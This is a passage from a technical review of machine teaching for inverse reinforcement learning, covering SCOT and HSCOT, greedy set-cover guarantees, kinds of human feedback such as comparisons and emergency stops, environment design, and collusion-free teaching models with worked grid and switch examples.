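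SCOT solves the second problem with a greedy method, which can select more walks than necessary. In an invented example with six half-spaces to cover, walk A supplies the first three, walk B the last three, and walk C numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. SCOT picks C first because it covers four, and then needs both A and B for the remaining two. It uses three walks, although A and B alone would have been enough.

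Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, gives a short proof of how bad this can get. Let every walk cost 1, and whenever the greedy method picks a walk, divide that cost equally among the half-spaces it newly covers. Now take any walk in the best possible set, and suppose it supplies k half-spaces. While i of them are still uncovered, the greedy method could pick this walk at a price of 1/i for each, so it never pays more than that for the next one. The k half-spaces together therefore cost at most

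$$H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1k \approx \ln k$$

Adding this up over the best set shows that the greedy set is at most H_k times as large, where k is the largest number of half-spaces any one walk supplies. Feige proves that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better than the logarithm in general, unless a wide range of problems are much easier than computer scientists believe. Larian and colleagues still use greedy covering in their 2026 successor to SCOT.

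The correct guarantee is quite informative for single state-action pairs. With four actions, a pair supplies at most three half-spaces, and H₃ is 1.83. The smallest sets that cover every half-space in the 9×9 grids must therefore average at least 17.16/1.83, or 9.4 pairs. The largest sets from volume removal averaged only 8.45 pairs, so they must have missed needed half-spaces in some grids. The guarantee is looser for whole walks, because a 20-step walk can supply up to 60 half-spaces, and H₆₀ is 4.7.

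The smallest set of demonstrations that covers every half-space may also be larger than the teaching problem requires. Covering every half-space works for any reward in the class that the learner might choose, except those at the edge of the class. But a particular learner chooses one reward by its own rule and may arrive at a good one with less evidence, much as the support vector machine did with a threshold. A teacher who tolerates some policy loss could also stop earlier. SCOT does not use either possibility to shorten its set.

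This affects one of Brown and Niekum's applications, which uses SCOT as a benchmark for active IRL, where the learner chooses the states in which it receives demonstrations. SCOT can't be an active learner, because it requires the optimal policy, but its sequence of demonstrations approximates the best queries a learner could have made. Brown and Niekum tested three strategies from the literature on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features, where each query returned an optimal 20-step walk. One strategy picks the state where the learner is least certain which action is best, and another picks the walk that should change the learner's beliefs the most. The third picks the state where the learner's current best guess has the highest risk, measured by the 95th percentile of policy loss.

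All three performed about equally well for the first few questions. Later on, asking about the most uncertain action was no better than asking at random, while the risk-based strategy came close to SCOT. Brown and Niekum call SCOT's result a lower bound on the number of questions. Strictly, only the smallest possible teaching set gives a lower bound, and SCOT's may be larger. Coming close to SCOT is still a strong result, because SCOT uses the true reward function to choose its demonstrations, but there could be better questions that neither finds.

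### Learners that plan for themselves

SCOT's half-spaces also rest on an assumption about the learner. Each one compares two actions on the understanding that the agent follows the teacher's policy afterwards. Bayesian IRL makes a different comparison. For each candidate reward, it works out the best behaviour under that reward, and checks whether the demonstrated action would be best if the agent went on to behave in that way. For a candidate w, the two conditions are

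$$\text{SCOT:}\;\; w \cdot \mu_{\pi^*}^{(s,a)} \ge w \cdot \mu_{\pi^*}^{(s,b)} \qquad\qquad \text{learner:}\;\; Q^*_w(s,a) \ge Q^*_w(s,b)$$

where Q*_w is the return from an action followed by the best behaviour under w. The conditions agree for any w that makes the teacher's whole policy optimal, including the true one. They can disagree for the wrong candidates, which are the ones that teaching has to exclude. Brown and Niekum prove that three common kinds of IRL impose the second condition when demonstrations are free of errors, and then treat it as though it were the first.

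This example, which is not from their paper, shows what can go wrong. In state s, action a leads to state x, and action b ends the task with a reward of 0. Both actions in x end the task, one with a reward of w and the other with a reward of −w. The teacher's weight is 1, so the teacher takes a and then the action with reward w.

SCOT finds one half-space here, w ≥ 0. In s, taking a and then following the teacher's policy yields a discounted w, while taking b yields 0. In x, the two actions yield w and −w, which gives the same half-space. If each demonstration is a single state-action pair, either pair covers this half-space, so SCOT may choose "take a in s" and stop.

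But a learner that plans for itself can explain this pair just as well with w = −1. Under that weight, it would go to x and take the other action, which gives a reward of −w = 1, so a is again better than b. Because a is worth at least 0 whatever w is, the demonstration doesn't rule out any value of w. A learner that settles on w = −1 will go to x and lose 1 where the teacher would have gained 1. The first move from the top right of the six-cell grid is misleading in the same way, because it also fits weights that reward staying in white cells.

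Showing the whole walk repairs this when actions have certain outcomes. Suppose a learner has seen the walk to its end and accepts only weights under which every action on it was best. Then the walk itself is the best behaviour under those weights, from any point along it. So for an action a on the walk and any alternative b,

$$w \cdot \mu_{\pi^*}^{(s,a)} = Q^*_w(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*_w(s,b) \;\ge\; w \cdot \mu_{\pi^*}^{(s,b)}$$

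The last step holds because the best behaviour after b is at least as good as the teacher's behaviour after b. Any weights the learner accepts therefore also lie in SCOT's half-spaces. In the example, the second action implies that w ≥ −w, which excludes every negative weight.

The repair is incomplete if the walk ends before the task is finished, because the learner can then assume any continuation. It also fails when actions have random outcomes. If a leads to x half the time and to another state y the other half, a walk through x doesn't show what the teacher would have done in y. The teacher would need to provide more walks until the learner had seen an action in every state that the policy might reach from s.

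How much harm is done by the flaw in the proof that covering SCOT's list is always enough depends on the environment. It did little in the test on 9×9 grids, even though that test used single pairs and a learner that plans for itself, the combination most at risk. SCOT's sets left only 0.7% of actions wrong, while the version that kept redundant half-spaces showed four times as many cells and left 0.6% wrong. Brown and Niekum attribute the small differences to randomness in the learner's search for a reward, and there is little sign of any other cause.

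### Learners that copy actions, and teachers who leave the optimal path

The problem disappears for a learner that doesn't plan. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, study a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward. It scores each action by a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s,a), and takes the one with the highest score. If the teacher demonstrates a in state s, the learner keeps only the weights for which

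$$w \cdot \big(\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every other action } b$$

These are half-spaces again, but the features describe the action itself rather than its consequences. Later actions therefore don't affect what a demonstration excludes, and single pairs are as safe as whole walks. The strict inequality also removes the edges of the region, where a tie could lead the learner to choose a different action.

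One of their examples is a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if several are tied. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the rule to a learner whose features are the slot number and the number of edges. On the first board, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the teacher takes the one on the right, so the weight on the slot number must be positive. On the second, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. The teacher takes the one in slot 1, which shows that one edge outweighs five slots. These two inequalities determine the correct choice on every other board. Two boards are enough largely because the features already contain everything relevant to the rule.

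Like SCOT, Bharti and colleagues' algorithm uses linear programming to find the non-redundant half-spaces and set cover to find the states that supply them. They prove that a set of demonstrations teaches this learner the policy if and only if it supplies every non-redundant half-space. They also prove that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, even with three features. Brown and Niekum had shown only that a method for set cover would solve the teaching problem, which left open whether teaching might be easier. Bharti and colleagues show that any set cover problem can be turned into a teaching problem, so teaching is at least as hard. The hardness result also applies to SCOT's covering problem, because a reward learner faces essentially the same inequalities in a task that ends after one move, where there is nothing to plan.

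Bharti and colleagues state that the greedy version of their algorithm finds a set within a factor of log(|A| − 1) of the minimum size, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions that factor would be zero, so the bound can only be approximate. Young's bound gives the exact form, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(|A| − 1), which is 1 for two actions and 1.5 for three. The greedy method may do better than its guarantee in practice. On 12 constructed problems for which they knew the smallest set, it found a set of that size every time.

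Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm and SCOT both restrict the teacher to demonstrating optimal behaviour. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, drop this restriction because they want to teach how the environment works. Their example is someone learning billiards by watching an expert. A good player leaves easy shots for the next turn, so a learner who sees only good play will rarely see a difficult shot. A good teacher would set up difficult shots on purpose, even though this is poor play.

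Teaching the whole environment can take far more examples. Walsh and Goschin compare this with teaching only the optimal policy, using a row of slot machines with different chances of paying out. If the learner knows that only one machine is the best, the teacher can teach the optimal policy by playing that machine once. To teach the payout rates, the teacher has to play every machine many times, since each result is partly luck. By their formula, teaching the rates of ten machines to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 plays of each, or 3,000 in total. SCOT's sets can be small partly because the learner already knows how the environment works and only has to learn the reward.

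## Teaching across several environments and with other kinds of feedback

SCOT finds a small set of demonstrations for one environment, but a learner that has seen them may still go wrong in another. In the six-cell grid, for example, demonstrations can't show whether the grey cell is more than 9.1 times as bad as a white one, which matters once the owner closes the bottom row. The teacher could settle this with one walk in the altered grid. With weights of (−1, −3), the teacher would go from the top right through the grey cell instead of staying put for ever. The walk therefore implies

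$$1.81\,w_0 + 0.9\,w_1 \ge 10\,w_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_1 \ge 9.1\,w_0$$

so a step in the grey cell is at most 9.1 times as bad as a step in a white one. Together with the lower limit of 2.539 from the original grid, this narrows the wedge of possible weights from 21.5 degrees to 15.2.

### What one environment leaves open

Feedback constrains the weights only through differences in feature counts between the paths an environment allows. Suppose a robot's features are grass, gravel and mud, and its first environment has no mud. Every path there has a mud count of zero, so changing the weight on mud wouldn't affect any choice between paths. The same would be true if every path crossed the same amount of mud.

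Larian and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let V₁ be the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding the differences in feature counts between possible paths in an environment M₁. If a second environment M₂ allows a difference outside V₁, some weights agree with all the error-free feedback anyone could give in M₁ but conflict with feedback from M₂.

The proof constructs such weights. Let u be the part of the new difference that is perpendicular to V₁, and add a multiple of it to the true weights:

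$$w' = w^* + c\,u, \qquad w' \cdot \Delta = w^* \cdot \Delta \quad \text{for every difference } \Delta \text{ in } M_1$$

The new weights rank all paths in M₁ as the true ones do, but they reverse at least one ranking in M₂ if c has the right sign and is large enough. In the example, u points along the mud axis. If the true weights are −1, −2 and −5, a learner that infers −1, −2 and +5 behaves perfectly in the first environment but seeks out mud in the second.

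The theorem is about rankings, and a wrong ranking doesn't always lead to wrong behaviour. The robot might never have to choose between the two paths it ranks in the wrong order, because both are bad or because they start from different places.

Larian and colleagues illustrate the problem with two grids that have the same white and grey features and the same true weights, but different layouts and a different terminal cell. For each grid, they work out the region of weights consistent with every optimal demonstration. The region for the first grid lies strictly inside the region for the second. A teacher therefore needs to give demonstrations only in the first grid, while a learner that has seen only the second may fail in the first.

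Demonstrations can leave this kind of ambiguity even where the theorem doesn't apply. The paths in the original six-cell grid already differ in every direction that two weights allow, but closing the bottom row still added information. Until then, the teacher had no reason to go through the grey cell, so no demonstration had shown how bad it was compared with standing still. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 other layouts of the same 2×3 size. Some reduced the possible weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

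### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

A person can also convey a reward by reacting to what a robot does. Larian and colleagues treat each kind of feedback as a choice of one path over another, and assume that the person never chooses the worse one. If Φ(ξ) is the discounted feature count of a path ξ, choosing ξ⁺ over ξ⁻ implies

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0$$

This is a half-space, as before. The kinds of feedback differ in which paths they compare:

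- A *demonstration* compares the teacher's action at each step with all the alternatives, so one walk gives many inequalities.
- A *comparison* is a choice between any two paths, which can both be bad and can start in different places.
- A *correction* replaces the robot's path with a better one from the same start.
- An *emergency stop* compares the robot's path with one that is identical up to the stop and then stays in the same place.

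The six-cell grid gives an example of each, for a teacher with weights of (−1, −3):

| Feedback | What the person does | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Walks the long way round from the top right | w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ |
| Comparison | Prefers the route through the grey cell to standing in the top right cell for ever | w₁ ≥ 9.1w₀ |
| Correction | Replaces the route through the grey cell with the long route | 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ |
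| Emergency stop | Halts a robot in the top right cell that was about to enter the grey cell and stay there | w₀ ≥ w₁ |

The comparison gives the same inequality as the walk in the altered grid, so another kind of feedback can sometimes replace a second environment. It can't when a feature is missing altogether, because the theorem covers all four kinds of feedback.

The emergency stop is easy to misread. Someone who sees the robot set off through the grey cell might press the button only because there is a better route. Under this model, the learner would conclude that standing still for ever is better than reaching the goal through the grey cell. That conclusion is false for this teacher, and the learner would wrongly exclude the true weights.

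Larian and colleagues report that the most informative kind of feedback depends on how much feedback the teacher gives. In one grid with two features, they drew five random items of each kind and measured the region of weights that remained. Demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations fall behind because they only compare the best behaviour with something else, so even an unlimited number can't show which of two bad paths is worse.

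The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than unlimited feedback of any other single kind. Part of this is immediate, since the other kinds are all special cases of comparisons and so can't exclude anything that comparisons don't. That the region is strictly smaller rests on an assumption that says nearly the same thing, namely that at least one comparison adds something the other kind of feedback doesn't imply. (The formulas for corrections and emergency stops also range over all paths, including corrections and stops that no sensible person would make. They need to be limited to those the person would choose.)

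The change in order is a result about the limit of unlimited feedback. Larian and colleagues also simulated eight finite budgets from 1 to 20 items, with 100 random draws for each. In these simulations, comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 items or more but never overtook them.

But those draws were random, and a teacher who chooses comparisons can do much better. In the six-cell grid, the comparison in the table and a second one, between the long route and the route through the grey cell, together confine the weights to the 15.2-degree wedge. Those two comparisons convey more than all possible demonstrations in that grid. The simulations show that a random demonstration is more informative than a random comparison, but they don't show which a good teacher should use when only a few items are allowed. They also count a whole walk and a choice between two paths as one item each,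 although the walk may take a person far more effort.

### Choosing environments, then feedback

Larian and colleagues' algorithm, hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), extends SCOT to a collection of environments. The teacher knows the true weights and how every environment works. The teacher aims to use as few environments as possible and then, within those, as few items of feedback as possible. The algorithm has three steps.

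1. List the inequalities that each possible item of feedback would supply in each environment, and delete duplicates.
2. Pick the environment that can supply the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments can supply the whole list.
3. Within the chosen environments, pick the item of feedback that supplies the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until none is left.

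Both choices are made by greedy set cover, so each can use more than the minimum. HSCOT's published steps also omit SCOT's deletion of redundant inequalities, so HSCOT may show more than necessary.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two simulated domains, 6×6 grids and small mazes called LavaMiniGrid. The mazes had four features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava, and a small penalty per step. For each domain they generated 50 environments with the same true weights, held out 10 for testing, and repeated this with 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of feedback items at random across the environments. The learner used a form of IRL that maximises the margin by which the reward separates the preferred behaviour from the alternatives.

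With HSCOT, the learner had no policy loss in the held-out grids for any kind of feedback, and almost none in the held-out lava mazes. Uniform teaching left a loss in every case. HSCOT also used somewhat fewer environments on average:

| Feedback | Grids: HSCOT | Grids: uniform | Lava: HSCOT | Lava: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
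| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The budgets were probably small. Five or six random draws from 40 environments would include about 5.2 different ones, so the grid learner probably saw only five or six demonstrations. Since both methods used a similar number of environments, the gain must come mainly from HSCOT's choice of environments and feedback.

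Uniform teaching picks both the environments and the feedback at random, so the experiment doesn't show which choice mattered more, although Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing environments well is critical. A fairer test of that conclusion would pick environments at random and then choose the feedback within them carefully. They also report that HSCOT covered every inequality on its list while uniform teaching covered a small fraction, but HSCOT stops only when it has covered them all.

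Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback for HSCOT. Across all 50 lava mazes, the average loss was 0.188 after teaching with stops and zero with each of the other three kinds. Under uniform teaching in the lava mazes, however, stops did better than comparisons. People stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random paths rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

All of this took place in simulation, with error-free feedback and features the learner already knew. The held-out environments came from the same generator as the teaching environments. The theorem applies to the whole collection just as it does to a single environment, so if none of the 40 contained mud, the learner's weight on mud could still be anything. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments to future work.

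### When the learner chooses the environments

Using several environments to identify a reward predates HSCOT by about ten years, but in the earlier work an experimenter who doesn't know the reward chooses the environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to reveal a reward. *Representational* unidentifiability, such as the reward's unknown scale, remains in every environment, while *experimental* unidentifiability lasts only until the experimenter tries the right environment.

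They prove that an experimenter who can make any state lead to any other can remove the second kind completely. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. Each round pairs up the remaining states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair, which halves the number of candidates. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The value of α at which the agent switches its choice gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can search for this value in all states at once, halving the range with each new environment. The number of environments therefore grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20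 environments are enough.

A teacher who knows the reward would need only four environments, by an argument that isn't in the paper. In the first, every state offers a choice between staying and moving to the best state, and the agent always moves. In the second, the choice is between staying and moving to the worst state, and the agent always stays. The third offers gambles that are just good enough to accept, and the fourth offers gambles that are just bad enough to refuse. As with a threshold, the teacher can choose examples at the boundary, while the experimenter has to search for it. But these figures are numbers of environments, and in each one the learner must see what the agent does in every state. With 100 states, that takes about 100 short demonstrations per environment.

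Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who must choose environments from a fixed list. Their greedy rule picks the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards, whatever the agent does there. They compare this rule with the best strategy that uses n environments. They prove that the greedy rule comes within ε of the volume that strategy can guarantee to remove, if the rule may use more than n environments, by a factor that grows with log(1/ε).

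They tested the rule in simulation on 10×10 mazes whose walls the experimenter could move. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. An agent that always takes the shortest path to the best cell doesn't reveal whether it values any other. If the walls make the best cell far away and another one close, the agent's path can show how much the closer cell is worth. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, choosing them by the better of two random methods reduced this error to 0.97, and choosing them by the greedy rule reduced it to 0.27. Most of the improvement came from using many different mazes, and choosing them carefully added a smaller but clear gain.

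### One reward behind many tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known reward for each task. For example, a driver's total reward might combine a bonus for parking the car with a general concern for other road users. The bonus is easy to write down and changes from task to task. The learner has to infer the general concern, which stays the same across tasks.

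If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure this hidden reward efficiently. In each state, the person either stays or moves to a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known bonus for staying and sees whether the person stays, which shows whether the hidden reward and the bonus together exceed zero. By adjusting the bonuses in all states at once, the learner halves the range of possible values for every hidden reward with each task. Seven tasks are enough to find rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however many states there are. The known bonuses also provide a unit, so the learner finds the rewards' actual size, which ordinary demonstrations can't reveal, as well as their ratios.

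Changing the task can therefore sometimes replace changing the environment. In the six-cell grid, a teacher with weights of (−1, −3) would switch to the route through the grey cell if the owner offered a bonus of more than 0.46 for each step in that cell. But Amin and colleagues point out that if some combination of features has the same total under every policy, no choice of task rewards can reveal its weight. This is essentially the obstacle in Larian and colleagues' theorem. Amin and colleagues also prove that when no such combination exists, a suitable series of task rewards identifies the hidden reward, and that the result is more accurate when the policies differ more in their feature counts.

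They also consider a learner that has no say over its tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε. The learner encloses all the weights that are still possible in an ellipsoid and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then draws a smaller one around the rest. For d features, the number of mistakes is at most

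$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

even if an adversary picks the tasks. With five features and ε = 0.01, in units that the paper normalises, this is about 400. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can keep the number of mistakes below the order of d log(1/ε).

This guarantee limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but does not ensure that it ever identifies the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration may be enough to teach the learner to do that task well, but the learner will learn nothing about any other task. It might make its remaining mistakes years later, when the tasks change.

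### Looking for the environment where the learner would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by the harm that the remaining uncertainty could do. The learner holds a probability distribution P over possible rewards and looks for the environment T that solves

$$\max_T \; \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P}\big[\text{return}^*_{R,T} - \text{return}_{R,T}(\pi)\big]$$

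The difference in brackets is the policy loss of π in T if R is the true reward. The learner finds the policy with the lowest expected loss in each environment, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest expected loss is highest. This method ignores uncertainty that could never affect behaviour. It also avoids mazes with no way out, since all policies do equally well there.

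The paper proves that if the quantity above reaches zero, the average of the rewards the learner still thinks possible leads to optimal behaviour in every environment on the list. The proof gives no bound on how many demonstrations this takes.

The other evidence comes from simulations. In one maze task, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. After watching two walks in each of three chosen mazes, the learner located all three goals and the lava. Learners that saw one fixed maze failed to find all the goals because the expert kept going to the same one. Learners that saw randomly generated mazes also failed, because the walls blocked the expert's way.

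The results were mixed on tasks with continuous movement. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations and then had to act in ten new environments. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, the average scores were:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
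| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

For the simulated walking robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, several environments were clearly better than one, but choosing them carefully was no better than choosing at random. On Swimmer, a program that copied the expert's actions from one environment scored 130, well above every method that inferred a reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the copied behaviour was extremely robust to changes in gravity and in the swimmer's body, so the learner had little to gain from knowing the reward.

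## Coding tricks and the rules that exclude them

SCOT and HSCOT choose demonstrations for a learner that already has its own way of drawing conclusions. If someone designs the teacher and the learner together, lessons can be much shorter, but they can also be worthless as evidence. For example, suppose the possible rules for labelling the numbers 1 to 10 are "everything from θ upwards is positive", with θ from 1 to 10. The teacher and the learner agree beforehand that the number 1 stands for θ = 10, the number 2 for θ = 9, and so on. To teach θ = 10, the teacher shows "1 is negative". That is true but excludes only θ = 1, so the learner has to get the answer from the agreed list.

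If a teacher and learner agree in advance which example stands for which rule, a single example can teach any rule, as long as there are at least as many possible examples as rules. Such an agreement is called a coding trick. Goldman and Kearns's teaching sets exclude coding tricks because the sets must work for every consistent learner, but that requirement also excludes a learner that reasonably assumes the teacher is trying to help. Later theorists looked for conditions that allow this assumption but not coding tricks.

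### A code for rewards

Demonstrations can easily carry a code. The teacher chooses where to start, so in the six-cell grid the five cells outside the goal could stand for five ratios between the grey and white penalties, such as 2.6, 3, 5, 10 and 50. A teacher with weights of (−1, −3), a ratio of 3, would start in the bottom middle cell, then go left and up to the goal. Optimal behaviour in this grid can't show which of the five ratios is right, but a learner with the list would know it from the starting cell, and would act correctly even after its owner closed the bottom row.

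A teacher can send longer messages when many routes are equally good. On an open 9×9 grid where every cell has the same reward, an agent that crosses from one corner to the opposite one makes eight moves right and eight moves down, in any order. There are 12,870 such orders, all with the same return. A teacher could use the choice of order to encode a weight to four digits, even though the turns in the path look harmless. A program that searched for the best teacher and learner at the same time could well find such codes, because they need the fewest demonstrations and leave no policy loss.

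### Goldman and Mathias's condition

Goldman and Mathias (1996), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, proposed the condition that most later work uses. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, state it as follows. For each rule h, the teacher has a set T(h) of examples with correct labels. The learner L turns any set of examples into a rule. The pair is successful if L(T(h)) = h for every h, and it is collusion-free if, for every h and every set of examples S,

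$$T(h) \subseteq S \;\text{ and }\; S \text{ is consistent with } h \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(S) = L(T(h))$$

Once the teacher's examples have led the learner to a rule, further examples that agree with that rule must not make the learner switch to a different one.

The code on the row of numbers fails this test. It uses "1 is negative" to teach θ = 10 and "2 is negative" to teach θ = 9, but both examples are true for both values of θ. A learner that sees both examples would have to keep θ = 10 and θ = 9 at the same time.

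One-example lessons can still pass. If "9 is positive" stands for θ = 9, "8 is positive" for θ = 8 and so on, the learner only has to pick the highest threshold that fits. Seeing "8 is negative" as well would confirm θ = 9.

The condition also excludes some teaching that is tailored to a particular learning algorithm, even when the teacher and the algorithm's designer have made no agreement. A support vector machine trained on 4 as a negative example and 6 as a positive one puts its threshold at 5. If the teacher adds 5.5 as a positive example, which is consistent with a threshold at 5, the machine moves its threshold to 4.75. In Zhu and colleagues' example with ridge regression, the teacher even gives a label that is false for the target, to offset the learner's bias.

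### What the learner may assume

In several models of teaching, the learner can assume more about the examples than that they are true. These models differ even on a small class of rules. Suppose that switches 1 and 2 can break separately or together, while switch 3 can break only if the other two work. This gives five rules to teach, and each example shows whether one switch works.

| What is broken | Classical | Recursive, preference-based | Subset | No-clash |
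|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2 and 3 work | 1 and 2 work | 3 works | 1 works |
| Only 1 | 1 broken, 2 works | 1 broken, 2 works | 2 works | 2 works |
| Only 2 | 1 works, 2 broken | 1 works, 2 broken | 1 works | 2 broken |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 broken | 1 and 2 broken | 1 broken | 1 broken |
| Only 3 | 3 broken | 3 broken | 3 broken | 3 broken |
| **Dimension** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

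In the classical model the learner assumes nothing about the teacher, so it takes all three switches to show that nothing is broken.

Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) introduced *recursive* teaching in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*. The teacher and the learner each set aside the rules with the smallest classical teaching sets, then repeat this with the remaining rules until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set needed at any stage. In the switch example, "only 3 is broken" is set aside first because it can be taught with one example. Two examples are then enough to teach that nothing is broken, because the learner assumes that a teacher who meant "only 3" would have shown the broken switch.

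In *preference-based* teaching, the learner ranks the rules, without cycles, and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. Ranking "nothing is broken" above "only 3 is broken" gives the same lessons as recursive teaching, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the two dimensions are equal for every finite class. No ranking can reduce the dimension to 1 here, because four of the rules cover every combination of switches 1 and 2, and the lowest-ranked of the four needs an example about each switch.

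*Subset* teaching, from the same 2011 paper, extends the assumption that the teacher is helpful. The learner assumes that the teacher is working from a smallest teaching set, so the teacher can show only a part of it that occurs in no other rule's set. "3 works" occurs only in the classical set for "nothing is broken", so it is enough for that rule. Once that set has been shortened to "3 works", the only set that still contains "2 works" is the one for "only 1 is broken", so "2 works" is enough for that rule. After one more round of shortening, every rule needs a single example.

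In *no-clash* teaching, the learner knows which examples the teacher would use for each rule. The only requirement is that no two rules clash, where two rules clash if each fits the other's examples. For instance, the teacher can use "1 works" to teach "nothing is broken", even though it also fits "only 2 is broken". These rules don't clash because the example for "only 2 is broken" is "2 broken", which doesn't fit "nothing is broken".

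The subset lessons in the table violate Goldman and Mathias's condition. "3 works" stands for "nothing is broken" and "2 works" for "only 1 is broken", yet both examples fit both rules, as in the code on the row of numbers. Zilles and colleagues used a different test for collusion, which requires a protocol to work for any ordering of the rules or examples, according to *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017). The no-clash lessons look worse by that standard. Switches 1 and 2 play identical parts in this class, so there is no reason why "1 works" should mean that nothing is broken while "2 works" means that switch 1 is broken. Someone has to decide that in advance, and no set of one-example lessons for this class can avoid clashes without such a decision.

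### Why no-clash teaching is the cheapest

Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that no collusion-free model, in Goldman and Mathias's sense, can have a smaller dimension than no-clash teaching. If two rules clash, the combined examples for both fit both rules. Given this combined set, a collusion-free learner would have to answer with the first rule, because the set contains that rule's examples and agrees with it, and with the second for the same reason. It can't give both answers, so a teacher in a collusion-free pair never has clashing rules.

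Conversely, for any teacher without clashes there is a learner that makes the pair collusion-free. The learner looks for a rule that fits all the examples it has seen and whose own teaching examples are all among them. There can't be two such rules, because they would clash. The condition is therefore equivalent to the absence of clashes, and the no-clash dimension is the smallest number of examples that the condition permits.

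If any combination of n switches may be broken, classical and recursive teaching both need n examples, while no-clash teaching needs n/2, rounded up. The teacher puts the switches into pairs and gives one example per pair, using the lessons in the first four rows of the table. Each example conveys one bit through the choice of switch and another through whether that switch works.

This saving is hard to distinguish from a code. A learner that concludes switch 1 is broken after hearing only that switch 2 works isn't using evidence about switch 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that collusion has no general definition. Their theorem gives the limit under one definition, which excludes codes that could fail if the learner saw more true examples but permits other conventions.

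The gap between no-clash and recursive teaching can be much wider than a factor of two. Simon (2022), in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, considers a tournament in which everyone plays everyone else once, and each player has a rule that covers that player and everyone they beat. The single example "Anna belongs" is enough to teach Anna's rule. If Anna beat Ben, her example doesn't fit Ben's rule, because his rule leaves out everyone who beat him, so the two can't clash. But if the results are random, any short list of wins and losses will fit many players. Simon proves that for some tournaments the recursive dimension grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of players. With a million players, his formula gives at least seven examples, compared with one for no-clash teaching.

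No-clash lessons are also harder to compute than recursive ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one example per rule is enough is NP-hard. In recursive teaching, the teacher can find the lessons quickly by repeatedly removing the easiest rules.

### VC dimension and an open question

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of points if every possible labelling of those points matches some rule in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The thresholds on the row of numbers have VC dimension 1, because no rule makes 3 positive and 7 negative. The class with three switches has VC dimension 2, because switches 1 and 2 can be in any combination but all three can't.

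The VC dimension determines how many random examples a learner needs, up to constants and the required accuracy. Theorists would like to know whether it also limits how many examples a teacher needs to choose. The number of chosen examples can't limit the VC dimension in return. Suppose a machine has k switches that can be set in any combination, and one lamp for each combination that lights only for that one. The VC dimension is k, but a teacher can convey any combination with one example, the lit lamp. This isn't a code, because the lit lamp rules out every other combination.

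In the direction that matters, the best general bound is loose. Kirkpatrick and colleagues combine their result with an earlier theorem about recursive teaching. For a class of VC dimension d, the combination gives

$$\text{no-clash dimension} \;\le\; \text{recursive dimension} \;\le\; 39.3752\,d^2 - 3.6330\,d$$

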